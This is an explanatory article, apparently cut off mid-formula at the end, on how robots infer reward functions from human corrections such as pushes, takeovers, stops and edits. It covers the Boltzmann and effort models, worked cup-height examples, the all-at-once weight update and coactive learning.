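# Inferring Rewards from Human Corrections

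## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is a correction not a demonstration?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest score. In IRL, the algorithm starts with observed behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful for tasks like driving, which most adults can do even though hardly anyone could write down the scoring rule they drive by. Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that whoever writes such a rule by hand must decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

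Classic IRL learns from demonstrations, which are complete runs of a task by a person who means to show how it should be done. People also reveal what they want by correcting a system that is acting or has proposed what it will do. They push a robot's arm aside, take the steering wheel, press the stop button or rewrite part of a plan. But people usually stop correcting once the behaviour is acceptable, so a method that treats the result as their ideal will learn the wrong reward.

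### States, rewards and weights

IRL uses the terms of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with a sequence of steps. At each step the world is in some *state*; for a robot arm carrying a cup, the state is the position and speed of every joint. The agent takes an *action*, such as a torque at the joints, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The reward function gives each state a number, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

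A separate number for every state would be hopeless to learn outside a toy problem. Most of the work on corrections therefore builds the reward from *features*, which are measured aspects of behaviour such as the cup's height above the table or its tilt. Each feature has a *weight* that fixes how much it counts:

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along it, and θᵢ is that feature's weight. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng modelled the expert as someone maximising a linear combination of features that the learner already knows. Inferring the reward then means inferring the weights.

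A robot that learns a person's reward function can compute a new policy when circumstances change, whereas a policy copied from the person fits the circumstances in which the robot observed it. In a small example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a person pushes a robot closer to one table, and the robot, having learned a reward from the push, also moves closer to a second table further along.

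### Too many rewards explain the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote the first machine-learning treatment of the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and they worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Take a task with finitely many states, and relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name a₁. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, no entry of the following vector is negative:

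(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

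A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes every behavior optimal, including the expert's. Any reward that passes also still passes when multiplied by a positive number. The ambiguity remains in less trivial cases. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes a four-state problem where one of the expert's actions leads by chance to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain why the expert keeps choosing that action.

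Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by adding criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Their algorithms favour a reward under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and they penalise large rewards so that most states have zero reward. The result is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. These criteria select a reward but add no evidence about the expert.

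Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform as well as the expert without identifying the true reward, provided the reward is linear in known features. A learner whose behaviour has the same average feature totals as the expert's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. A later critique noted that many policies share the same totals, and that when the expert behaves imperfectly, the learner may have to mix several policies to match the expert's totals.

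Imperfect behaviour is the deeper difficulty. Real drivers sometimes take a wrong turn, and a learner that assumes their behaviour is optimal must find a reward that justifies the mistake or fall back on something like the zero reward. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem. Most later work builds on the answer given in two papers from 2007 and 2008.

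### From perfect choices to likely ones

Ramachandran and Amir gave up looking for a single reward function. Their learner starts from a prior, a probability for every candidate reward before it has seen any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' rule with each action of the expert. The update needs a statement of how probable an action is if a given reward is the true one. They chose

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

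where Q* is the total reward that the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number α measures the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. A mistake now counts as improbable behaviour instead of impossible behaviour, so one wrong turn lowers the probability of the true reward a little and does not rule it out. Ng and Russell's method comes out as a special case: it returns the most probable reward when the expert is optimal, the learner knows the whole policy, and the prior favours rewards near zero.

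The two researchers tested the idea on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two simulated, flawed experts. One had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped just short of the optimum. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. Both experts, though, were trying to do the whole task as well as they could and fell a little short. The researchers explicitly assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not depend on what happened earlier.

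Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula by another road. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the feature totals in the data. They took the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference beyond what the totals require. Under it a trajectory has probability

P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

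where Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and the likelihood rises exponentially with reward.

The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, whereas the Bayesian model of 2007 assigns them to the actions available at each state. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get a quarter each, even though the driver has no preference among them.

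Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on position data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the true route's distance in 53 per cent of cases, against about 51 per cent for the action-by-action model and 43 per cent for a rule that picks the fastest route. Before training, they discarded roughly 30 per cent of all trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, so the test covers only longer, more direct trips with cleaner data.

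A general version of these models underlies much of the research on corrections. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, the *choice set*. The person's probability of choosing option c is

P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

with the sum running over every option c′ in the choice set. An option that is not itself a trajectory, such as pressing a button, first needs a translation into the trajectory that it brings about. Somebody who chooses according to this formula is *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form.

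The *rationality parameter* β determines how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks at random when β = 0, picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β = 1, and does so more than 99 per cent of the time when β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of every alternative. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by modelling someone who settles for good enough. Given only that a person comes within some margin of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann formula is the model that assumes the least else about their choices, and a wider margin means a smaller β. Since β and R appear only as a product, a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can behave identically under the formula,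 so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

Every learner, whichever formula it uses, has a *human model*, an assumed rule for how a person's reward produces their behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming something about how the two are related. The Boltzmann model assumes that a person is most likely to choose the best option in the choice set, but sometimes errs. That is a fair approximation for a taxi driver who plans a whole trip, but a passenger who says "left here" is correcting part of a route rather than choosing a whole one.

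### Pushes, takeovers, stops and edits

Corrections come in several forms, and what a learner can conclude depends on which options it supposes the person had.

In a *push*, the person applies force to a moving robot and displaces it. The options are all the displacements the person could have applied at that moment. A push lasts a second and the task may last a minute, so the learner must also estimate the *intended trajectory*, which is the full trajectory the person wanted. In a *takeover*, which lasts longer, the person seizes the controls, drives for a stretch and hands them back. The stretch resembles a demonstration, except that it begins from a situation the system created and the person might never have got into.

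A *stop* gives a person only two options, to halt the robot or let it continue. Jeon and colleagues represent the halt as a trajectory in which the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stays still. A person who presses the button shows that they prefer this truncated trajectory to the one the robot was about to complete, but reveals nothing about which third trajectory they would have liked.

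An *edit* changes something other than the motion in progress, such as a plan the system has proposed or the robot's surroundings. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay a robot's fixed motion while a person moves objects in virtual reality until the motion is acceptable. They use edits because a push alters too many things at once. When someone drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes posture, and any of these could have been the point. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop, and the cup beside it was irrelevant. None of the models identified the laptop as the object to avoid when learning from changes to the robot's motion, but one did when learning from edits to the scene. The authors generated all the data themselves, so the result concerns what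 edits can convey and leaves open whether ordinary users would make them.

The word *intervention* covers any human act that interrupts a running system, whether a push, a takeover or a stop.

### How corrections depart from demonstrations

A demonstration would look much the same whatever the robot had been planning, because the robot is passive while the person guides it. A correction, however, only makes sense relative to what the robot was doing. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), therefore record each correction as a pair of trajectories, the one the robot was following and the one after the person's change. For example, the same person will push a cup down if the robot holds it too high, lift it if it is too low, and leave it alone if the height is close enough. Without the robot's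 original plan, the pushes appear to contradict each other.

Corrections also cover only part of the task, and the person may leave the rest unchanged either because it is exactly right or because it is tolerable. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal without dirtying a rug. A demonstration rules out every reward function under which reaching the goal is bad, since the person could have gone elsewhere. A correction to the middle of the path does not rule these out, because the robot was already heading for the goal and every path the correction could have produced also ends there.

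Corrections also differ from demonstrations in how much effort people are willing to make. Robot arms are heavy, and people have other things to do. Losey and colleagues model the person's reward as the task reward minus a penalty, λ‖u‖², where u is the force the person applies and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily effort counts. Demonstrating takes effort too, but someone who has agreed to demonstrate a task has accepted the effort of doing all of it. Someone making a correction weighs each further improvement against the effort it takes, and may sensibly stop early. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes the usual interaction as one in which the robot acts on its best current estimate and the person slightly improves the result. The paper notes that such corrections need not be even noisily optimal.

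Finally, the person chooses when to intervene. A demonstration starts when the session starts, but an intervention comes after the person has watched for some seconds without acting, and those seconds are also evidence. A driver who lets two small swerves pass and grabs the wheel at the third is reacting to the history of the drive. The Bayesian model of 2007 assumed that people don't react to history in this way. The person also chooses the form of the intervention. As Jeon and colleagues observe, someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, and a learner could draw conclusions from that choice too.

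Corrections can still give a learner all the information it needs if the situations are well chosen. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), an algorithm selected which of 50 small grid worlds with lava to use for teaching a reward. Corrections brought mean regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, to zero across all 50 worlds. Demonstrations and pairwise comparisons did the same, while emergency stops left a mean regret of 0.188. However, people using a real robot do not choose their situations to suit the learner, and they get tired.

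### The cup at 80 centimetres

A one-dimensional example shows how much turns on the human model. A robot carries a cup across a table at a height of 80 cm. The person would like it at 20 cm. Being too high or too low costs the person the square of the distance from 20, and pushing costs λ times the square of the distance that they move the cup. They choose the height h that minimises

(h − 20)² + λ(h − 80)²

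This is a small version of the model Losey and colleagues use for whole trajectories. In their model, the probability of an intended trajectory rises with its task reward and falls with its squared distance from the robot's plan. Their running example is a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table.

Let λ be 1. If the person leaves the cup alone, the total cost is 60² = 3,600. If they push it all the way down to 20 cm, the height cost is zero but the effort cost is 3,600, so the total is the same. The total is lowest halfway, at 50 cm, where the two costs are 900 each and add up to 1,800. A perfectly rational person, with β at infinity, therefore stops pushing at 50 cm and lets go, even though they want the cup 30 cm lower.

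The robot must infer the ideal height from a correction in which a person moved it from 80 to 50. Three models of the human lead to very different estimates, and the one that includes effort gives a different estimate for each value of λ.

| How the learner reads the push | What it assumes | Ideal height it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstration | The person put the cup where they want it | 50 cm |
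| Mere improvement | 50 cm is closer to the ideal than 80 cm | Anywhere below 65 cm |
| Improvement at a price, λ taken as 0.5 | The person stopped when further effort no longer paid | 35 cm |
| Improvement at a price, λ taken as 1 | The same | 20 cm |
| Improvement at a price, λ taken as 2 | The same | −10 cm, below the table |

Treating the push as an optimal demonstration gives an estimated ideal height of 50 cm, and lowering β does not correct this error. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.01, their stopping points scatter around 50 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A learner that treats each push as a noisy demonstration will average them and again estimate 50 cm, with more confidence after every push. The error remains because the learner's Boltzmann model assumes that pushes scatter around the person's ideal, when they scatter around a compromise between that ideal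 and the robot's starting height. If the robot had started at 60 cm, the same person would have stopped around 40 cm.

If the learner assumes only that the push from 80 cm to 50 cm brought the height closer to the ideal, it concludes that the ideal is below the midpoint of 65 cm. That conclusion is true, and it would be true for any perfectly rational person, however heavily they weighed effort, since going part of the way towards a goal brings them closer to it. But it is weak, because heights of 60, 20 and 0 cm all remain possible, and the learner needs further corrections or a prior to choose among them.

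Modelling the effort recovers the ideal height g exactly if the learner has the right λ. The solution is g = 50 − 30λ, so an error of 0.1 in λ moves the estimate by 3 cm. A learner that gives effort too little weight, with λ = 0.5, infers 35 cm and keeps the cup too high. One that gives it too much, with λ = 2, infers that the person wanted the cup 10 cm below the tabletop but stopped early to save effort. Treating the push as an optimal demonstration is the same as setting λ to zero, which assumes that effort doesn't matter to the person. One push gives only one number, 50, but the effort model has two unknowns, so every pair of g and λ on that line explains the push equally well.

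## How does a robot turn a push into an estimate of the reward?

Most robots that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The most common controller for these robots, impedance control, makes the arm act as if a spring connected it to its planned trajectory. The arm yields when someone pushes it and returns to the plan when they let go. Someone who wants the robot to carry a cup lower therefore has to hold the arm down until the task ends.

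In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The robot plans its motion by maximising a reward function, so a wrong plan suggests that the reward function is wrong, and the push is evidence about what it should be. They proposed that the robot should revise its reward function during the task and use the revised version to finish. Losey and colleagues later set out the method in full and added simulations.

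### The weights as a hidden state

The robot knows the features that might matter to the person, but not their weights θ. Bajcsy and colleagues treat θ as part of the state of the world, alongside the positions and speeds of the joints, except that no sensor can measure it. A Markov decision process with a hidden part of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot holds a belief b(θ), which gives a probability to every possible set of weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the person pushes:

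b_new(θ) ∝ P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) · b(θ)

Here x is the robot's state, u_r is the torque that its motors apply, and u_h is the torque that the person adds. For the probability of a push, the researchers use the Boltzmann model:

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

Q is the total reward from applying the combined torque now and behaving optimally afterward. A robot that treats pushes as disturbances is in effect using a uniform distribution instead. It assumes every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so its belief about the reward never changes.

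A push gives the robot information, as a sensor reading does, but it also moves the arm and takes effort from the person. A robot that solved the whole POMDP would account for all three when planning. It might, for instance, carry the cup a little higher than its best guess to find out whether the person objects. But the state for a seven-joint arm includes 14 positions and speeds, plus one hidden weight for each feature, and the robot needs an answer within a second. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find exact solutions that fast even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. They therefore simplify the problem, and each simplification has a drawback.

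The researchers begin by planning as if the robot will learn the true weights at the next time step, an approximation called QMDP. This separates the problem into two easier ones, choosing the best motion under the current belief and revising that belief after a push. The robot then has no reason to experiment, because it plans as if it will soon know the weights anyway. It also plans as if it were alone, which the researchers consider an advantage because a robot should not rely on someone to push it into place.

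They then replace the belief with its peak, the single most probable set of weights. This discards all information about certainty, so a weight of zero that ten pushes have confirmed looks the same as one that no push has tested. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* keeps some of this information by using a Kalman filter, which tracks an estimate together with its likely error. The robot can then act to reduce its uncertainty while the person is still correcting it, and avoid relying on preferences it is unsure about once the person has stopped. In simulations, it learned faster than the single-estimate method, even when the simulated users' corrections had a bias that violated the filter's assumptions.

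The robot also plans a single trajectory, ξ_r, instead of computing a policy for every state. This trajectory has the highest reward under the robot's current weights. The robot follows it with impedance control and plans again after each push. Each new plan runs from the start of the task to the goal, even though the arm is already partway along. If the plan always began at the arm's current position, the arm would offer no resistance, and people use that resistance to judge where the robot is trying to go.

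### From one push to an intended trajectory

The robot still has to work out how probable the push was under different weights, and computing Q for every candidate would take too long. The reward of a complete trajectory is much easier to compute, since it is only a weighted sum of feature totals. The researchers therefore convert the push into the trajectory that the person seems to be asking for:

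ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

The trajectories are lists of waypoints. U_h is a list of the same length, with the push in the entry for the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the trajectory, and the matrix A determines how the change spreads to the waypoints before and after it.

A small case shows what A does. Suppose the plan has five waypoints, all 80 cm above the table, and the person pushes at the middle one. The first and last waypoints stay where they are. For the three between them, take the matrix that measures the difference between two trajectories by the difference in their velocities:

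A = [2, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 2]

The middle column of A's inverse is (½, 1, ½), so the neighbours of the corrected waypoint move half as far as it does. If μ times the push is −30 cm, the intended heights are 80, 65, 50, 65 and 80 cm. With the identity matrix in place of A, they would be 80, 80, 50, 80 and 80 cm, a sudden dip that hardly anyone would want. Losey and colleagues used the velocity matrix, and the 2017 experiments used one based on acceleration.

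Losey and O'Malley (2017) introduced the formula in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* so that people could reshape the next stretch of a robot's motion without guiding it all the way. After a fixed interval, their robot rejoins its original trajectory. In trials on a haptic device, which lets a user feel forces through a handle, people pushed less hard and performed better than with impedance control alone. But that robot had no reward function to revise, so a push affected only the stretch it deformed. Their method also assumes that the plan's overall timing is right. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that if a person pushes because the robot is moving too fast, the robot would need a different way to infer the intended trajectory.

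### Deriving the update

The researchers assume that the person picks an intended trajectory that has a high reward but stays close to the robot's plan, because bigger changes take more effort:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Z(θ)

The normaliser Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over every trajectory that the person might have intended. Nobody can compute that sum in real time, so the researchers use Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic approximation around one point and turns the sum into a Gaussian integral with a known answer. They expand around the robot's own plan and obtain

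P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

They also give the weights a Gaussian prior, centred on the robot's initial weights θ₀ with variance α, and assume that each push is independent of the others once θ is known. Taking logarithms and leaving out everything that does not contain θ, the most probable weights are those that maximise

Σ θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). Each new push simply adds another term, so the robot can forget the earlier ones and apply

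θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The robot raises a feature's weight if the intended trajectory has more of that feature than the plan did, and lowers the weight if the trajectory has less. The variance α now serves as the step size. Losey and colleagues call this *all-at-once* learning, because one push can change every weight. Coactive learning uses the same update but starts from different assumptions.

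The Laplace step makes the update ignore λ, the weight of effort, which strongly affected the inferred ideal height in the previous section's cup example. λ drops out because the penalty ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² does not contain θ, but in the exact formula it would still matter through Z(θ). Take a single feature that increases by one unit for every unit of distance d that the person pushes. The exact log-likelihood is θd − λd² − θ²/4λ, plus a constant, and it peaks at θ = 2λd. The same push therefore reveals a stronger preference when pushing takes more effort. The approximate log-likelihood is θd − λd², which keeps rising as θ grows. The missing term, θ²/4λ, accounts for the fact that a person with very strong preferences would have pushed further. Without it, only the prior keeps the weight finite, and a robot that received the same push ten times without changing its plan would move the weight ten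 times as far as one push would.

### A lower cup, and a tilted one

Suppose the robot's reward has two features, the height of the cup and its tilt. The robot's plan scores 0.8 for height and 0.1 for tilt. The person pushes the arm down, and because the arm has several joints, the push also turns the wrist. The intended trajectory scores 0.5 for height and 0.3 for tilt. If both weights start at zero and α = 1, the update gives

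θ = (0, 0) + (0.5 − 0.8, 0.3 − 0.1) = (−0.3, +0.2)

The robot has learned to penalize height, as the person meant. It has also learned to reward tilting the cup. The new weights score four possible trajectories as follows.

| Trajectory | Height | Tilt | Reward under the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's original plan | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| The pushed trajectory | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
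| Equally low, with the original tilt | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.13 |
| Equally low, with the cup nearly on its side | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.03 |

The pushed trajectory scores higher than the plan, as expected from the derivation. However, the low and nearly upright trajectory, which the person would presumably like best, scores lower than the one they produced by accident, and spilling the coffee scores highest. A smaller α doesn't help, because it shrinks both weights proportionally and so doesn't change the ranking of these four trajectories. To bring the tilt weight back to zero, the person has to push again, reducing the tilt by 0.2 without changing the height. Losey and colleagues also tested a version that updates only the feature that changed most, which would have left the tilt weight unchanged.

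How much harm such side effects do depends on what else changes along with what the person cares about. The cup beside the laptop misled the models that Ngui and colleagues tested, but when the laptop stood alone, every model learned from the robot's movements to keep away from it.

### Trying the method in simulation and on a real arm

To test how much their shortcuts hurt performance, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot that moves in a plane and carries a cup to a table. At first the robot optimises only the length of its path, but a simulated person wants the cup nearer table level. One version of the robot used the update above, and another kept a full belief over the unknown weight, which was feasible because the researchers allowed that weight only two values, 0 and 1. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the Boltzmann model, normalised regret was 0.62 with the update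 and 0.55 with the full belief. The researchers called this gap negligible compared with the regret of a robot that used only impedance control. When the simulated person instead guided the robot back to the desired trajectory each time it strayed too far, the full belief again did better, and the person had to correct the robot at one fewer time step.

But the robot with the full belief also planned as if it would soon know the weights. The comparison therefore shows how much performance is lost through the single estimate and the later shortcuts, but not how much is lost by giving up experiments. The problem also had only one unknown weight with two possible values, so it provides limited evidence about a robot with ten features.

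Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn a reward or could just adopt the intended trajectory as its new plan. The robot was about to carry coffee over a laptop. When it only deformed its plan, each push shifted the path locally, and the changes built up slowly. When it instead learned reward weights from the same deformations, it replanned the rest of the path, and after four corrections it kept clear of the laptop without further help.

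The first user study used a JACO2, an arm with seven joints. The ten participants were all from the Berkeley community, had technical backgrounds, and had never used the arm. In each of three tasks, the robot carried a cup and made a mistake that they had to correct. It tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above the table in another, and carried it over a laptop in the third. Each participant did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control alone. The researchers chose the correct behaviour, showed it to the participants beforehand, and asked them to achieve it with as little intervention as possible.

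People used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with impedance control, and the robot's behaviour came closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot higher for understanding what they wanted (5.10 against 1.70) and for collaboration (4.80 against 1.80). They did not find it more predictable, rating how easy it was to anticipate its response at 4.70, against 4.90 for impedance control, a difference that chance could easily explain. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". On a second attempt at the task, people improved marginally with impedance control but not with the learning robot, which the researchers took as a sign that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

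The impedance robot's low rating for understanding is unsurprising, since it could not learn. The savings in force and time are better evidence that the method is useful, but the conditions were favourable. The learning robot already had the right features and had only one weight to learn in each task, so a push meant to lower the cup could not accidentally teach it something about tilt. Participants were also working towards a trajectory the researchers had shown them, so the study tested whether participants can convey a given goal, not whether the robot can discover people's own preferences.

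### When a push makes sense only with the next one

The derivation assumed that pushes are independent once the weights are known. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe a task where this assumption fails badly. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. The person wants the bag moved to the other side without being squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. They have to push one arm towards the correct side, which squeezes the bag, and then push the other arm after it, which restores the bag's shape.

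Suppose the first push raises a squeezing feature by 0.4, the second lowers it by 0.4, and the robot uses the all-at-once update with α = 1. If the robot replans after the first push, it gives squeezing a weight of +0.4 and plans to squeeze the groceries. If it waits for both pushes, the changes cancel and it is indifferent to squeezing. It doesn't learn in either case that the person was protecting the bag.

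Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. Each push deforms the trajectory left by the one before, which produces a series of trajectories ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K. The *accumulated evidence* for a set of weights θ is

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−i) R(ξᵢ; θ) − λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²

where uᵢ is the i-th push and δ is a factor that makes earlier trajectories count for less. The intermediate trajectories appear in the sum because people avoid doing serious damage along the way, even when that would save them a push. The probability of the sequence is then approximately exp(D(θ)) / exp(D*(θ)), where D*(θ) is the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached if θ were correct.

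Dividing by the best achievable score restores the check that the Laplace step removed from the single-push method. If a candidate reward makes some of the pushes pointless, a person with that reward could have done better by saving the effort, so the candidate loses probability. This division requires extra computation, because finding D* means choosing both when to push and how hard. Li and colleagues sample the push times at random and optimise the forces for each sample. They do this before the task begins, for a limited set of candidate weights, so during the task the robot only has to compute D and look up D*.

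The researchers compared learning from the whole sequence of pushes with two other methods. One treated every push as independent, and the other waited until the end and compared the final trajectory with the robot's original plan. In an online experiment, 15 people steered simulated robots with the arrow keys. With a single robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could correct the path almost perfectly. With a team of two robots that had to keep formation, the final-trajectory method was much less accurate.

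Nine other people then corrected a pair of real arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each, while the robot had to identify the right reward among three candidates. Over 45 trials, the sequence method was right 37 times (82.22 per cent), the final-trajectory method 24 times (53.33 per cent) and the independent method 14 times (31.11 per cent). Treating the pushes as independent was therefore no better than guessing, which would have been right about 15 times. The independent method sometimes favoured the right reward at first and moved away from it as more pushes came in.

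The experiment used a task in which people could not fix everything at once, and it limited them to one arm at a time. It shows that linked pushes can mislead a learner, but it does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use. The learner also had to choose among only three options, which always included the correct answer. This is much easier than estimating continuous weights.

### How far should a correction spread?

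All these methods depend on the matrix A, which turns a change at one moment into a change to the whole trajectory. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) studied the choice of A by itself. In their set-up, the person watches the entire motion, then picks one waypoint and moves the arm to where it should have been. The robot looks for the trajectory that passes through the corrected waypoint, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise differs as little as possible from its plan, where A determines how the difference is measured. If A is the identity matrix, which corresponds to Euclidean distance, only the corrected waypoint moves. With the velocity matrix, the change fades steadily towards both ends. The Gaussian kernel has a width setting that lets the designer choose how far the change spreads. The robot then applies the same update to its weights in all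 three cases.

Zhang and Dragan generated 25 random scenes for each combination of object count and number of object types, and gave each scene a random true reward. A simulated user always corrected the waypoint furthest from its ideal position. In simple scenes, spreading the correction widely led to better behaviour over time. Narrow spreading worked better in cluttered scenes. There, a wide change also moves the rest of the path relative to objects the user wasn't thinking about, and the robot changes the weights for those objects too. This is the same mistake as with the tilted cup, except that it happens along the path instead of at the wrist. The velocity matrix did somewhat better than Euclidean distance overall, except in scenes with both many objects and many types.

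They then asked 26 Berkeley students to teach a JACO2 arm to carry a cup low over the table and away from a laptop, using up to five corrections for each of two matrices. The velocity matrix led to better trajectories than Euclidean distance, but the advantage was only marginally significant in one of the two environments. Participants also said that its extrapolated trajectories were closer to what they had in mind and that they could more easily anticipate the robot's response. Predictability was the one quality that had not improved with the learning robot of Bajcsy and colleagues. This result suggests that it depends partly on how the robot extends a correction to the rest of the trajectory.

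The experiment also compared two ways of choosing a waypoint. Some participants had to correct the robot where it was furthest from the ideal trajectory, as the simulated user did, while others could choose freely. Those who chose freely taught the robot better, although they rated its trajectories lower. People may be better than a simple distance rule at picking which moments to correct. But the designer still has to choose a matrix before the task begins, and in the simulations the best choice depended on the scene. Zhang and Dragan suggested that a robot might learn the right spread from the user, or do without an intended trajectory.

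Later work has avoided some of the guesswork by asking for a longer correction. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections made by 120 people. Each correction replaced the rest of the robot's motion from the moment the person stepped in, so the learner can compare the new stretch with the one it replaced, either as a whole or at 30 matched points, without extrapolating from a single push. These comparisons were particularly effective for inferring where the person wanted the robot to go. Wang and Fitzgerald used them to train a nonlinear value function, whereas the 2017 method has a weight for each feature. They assumed only that the person preferred the new stretch to the old one.

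## What can be learned if a correction is only an improvement?

A learner can treat a correction as showing only that the person prefers the new behaviour to the old behaviour. In the cup example, the learner could then infer from one push only that the ideal height was below 65 cm. This assumption becomes more useful when the system acts on each correction and the person corrects the result, because each new attempt gives the person something new to improve.

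### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a theory on this idea. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The user would presumably have preferred a list that began with B and D, but there may be an even better list. Similarly, someone who fixes a few phrases in a machine translation improves it without producing the best translation.

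In each round of coactive learning, the system proposes something, ξ_r, and the person returns an improved version, ξ_h. For a robot these are trajectories, and for a search engine they are ranked lists. The person's reward is θ*·Φ(ξ), where the features Φ are known and the true weights θ* are not. The system starts with all its weights at zero, proposes whatever scores highest under its current weights, and after each correction applies

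θ ← θ + Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)

Shivaswamy and Joachims call this algorithm the *preference perceptron*. The ordinary perceptron, a classic method for sorting examples into classes, makes a similar update but needs the right answer each time. The formula is also the same as the all-at-once update for learning from a person's pushes on a robot, with a step size of 1. Losey and colleagues derived that update from a probability model of the person and several approximations, whereas coactive learning needs only a statement of how much the corrections help.

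That statement uses a number α between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the step size of the same name. Let ξ* be the best possible response to the situation. Feedback is *α-informative* if, in every round,

R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r) ≥ α(R(ξ*) − R(ξ_r)) − s

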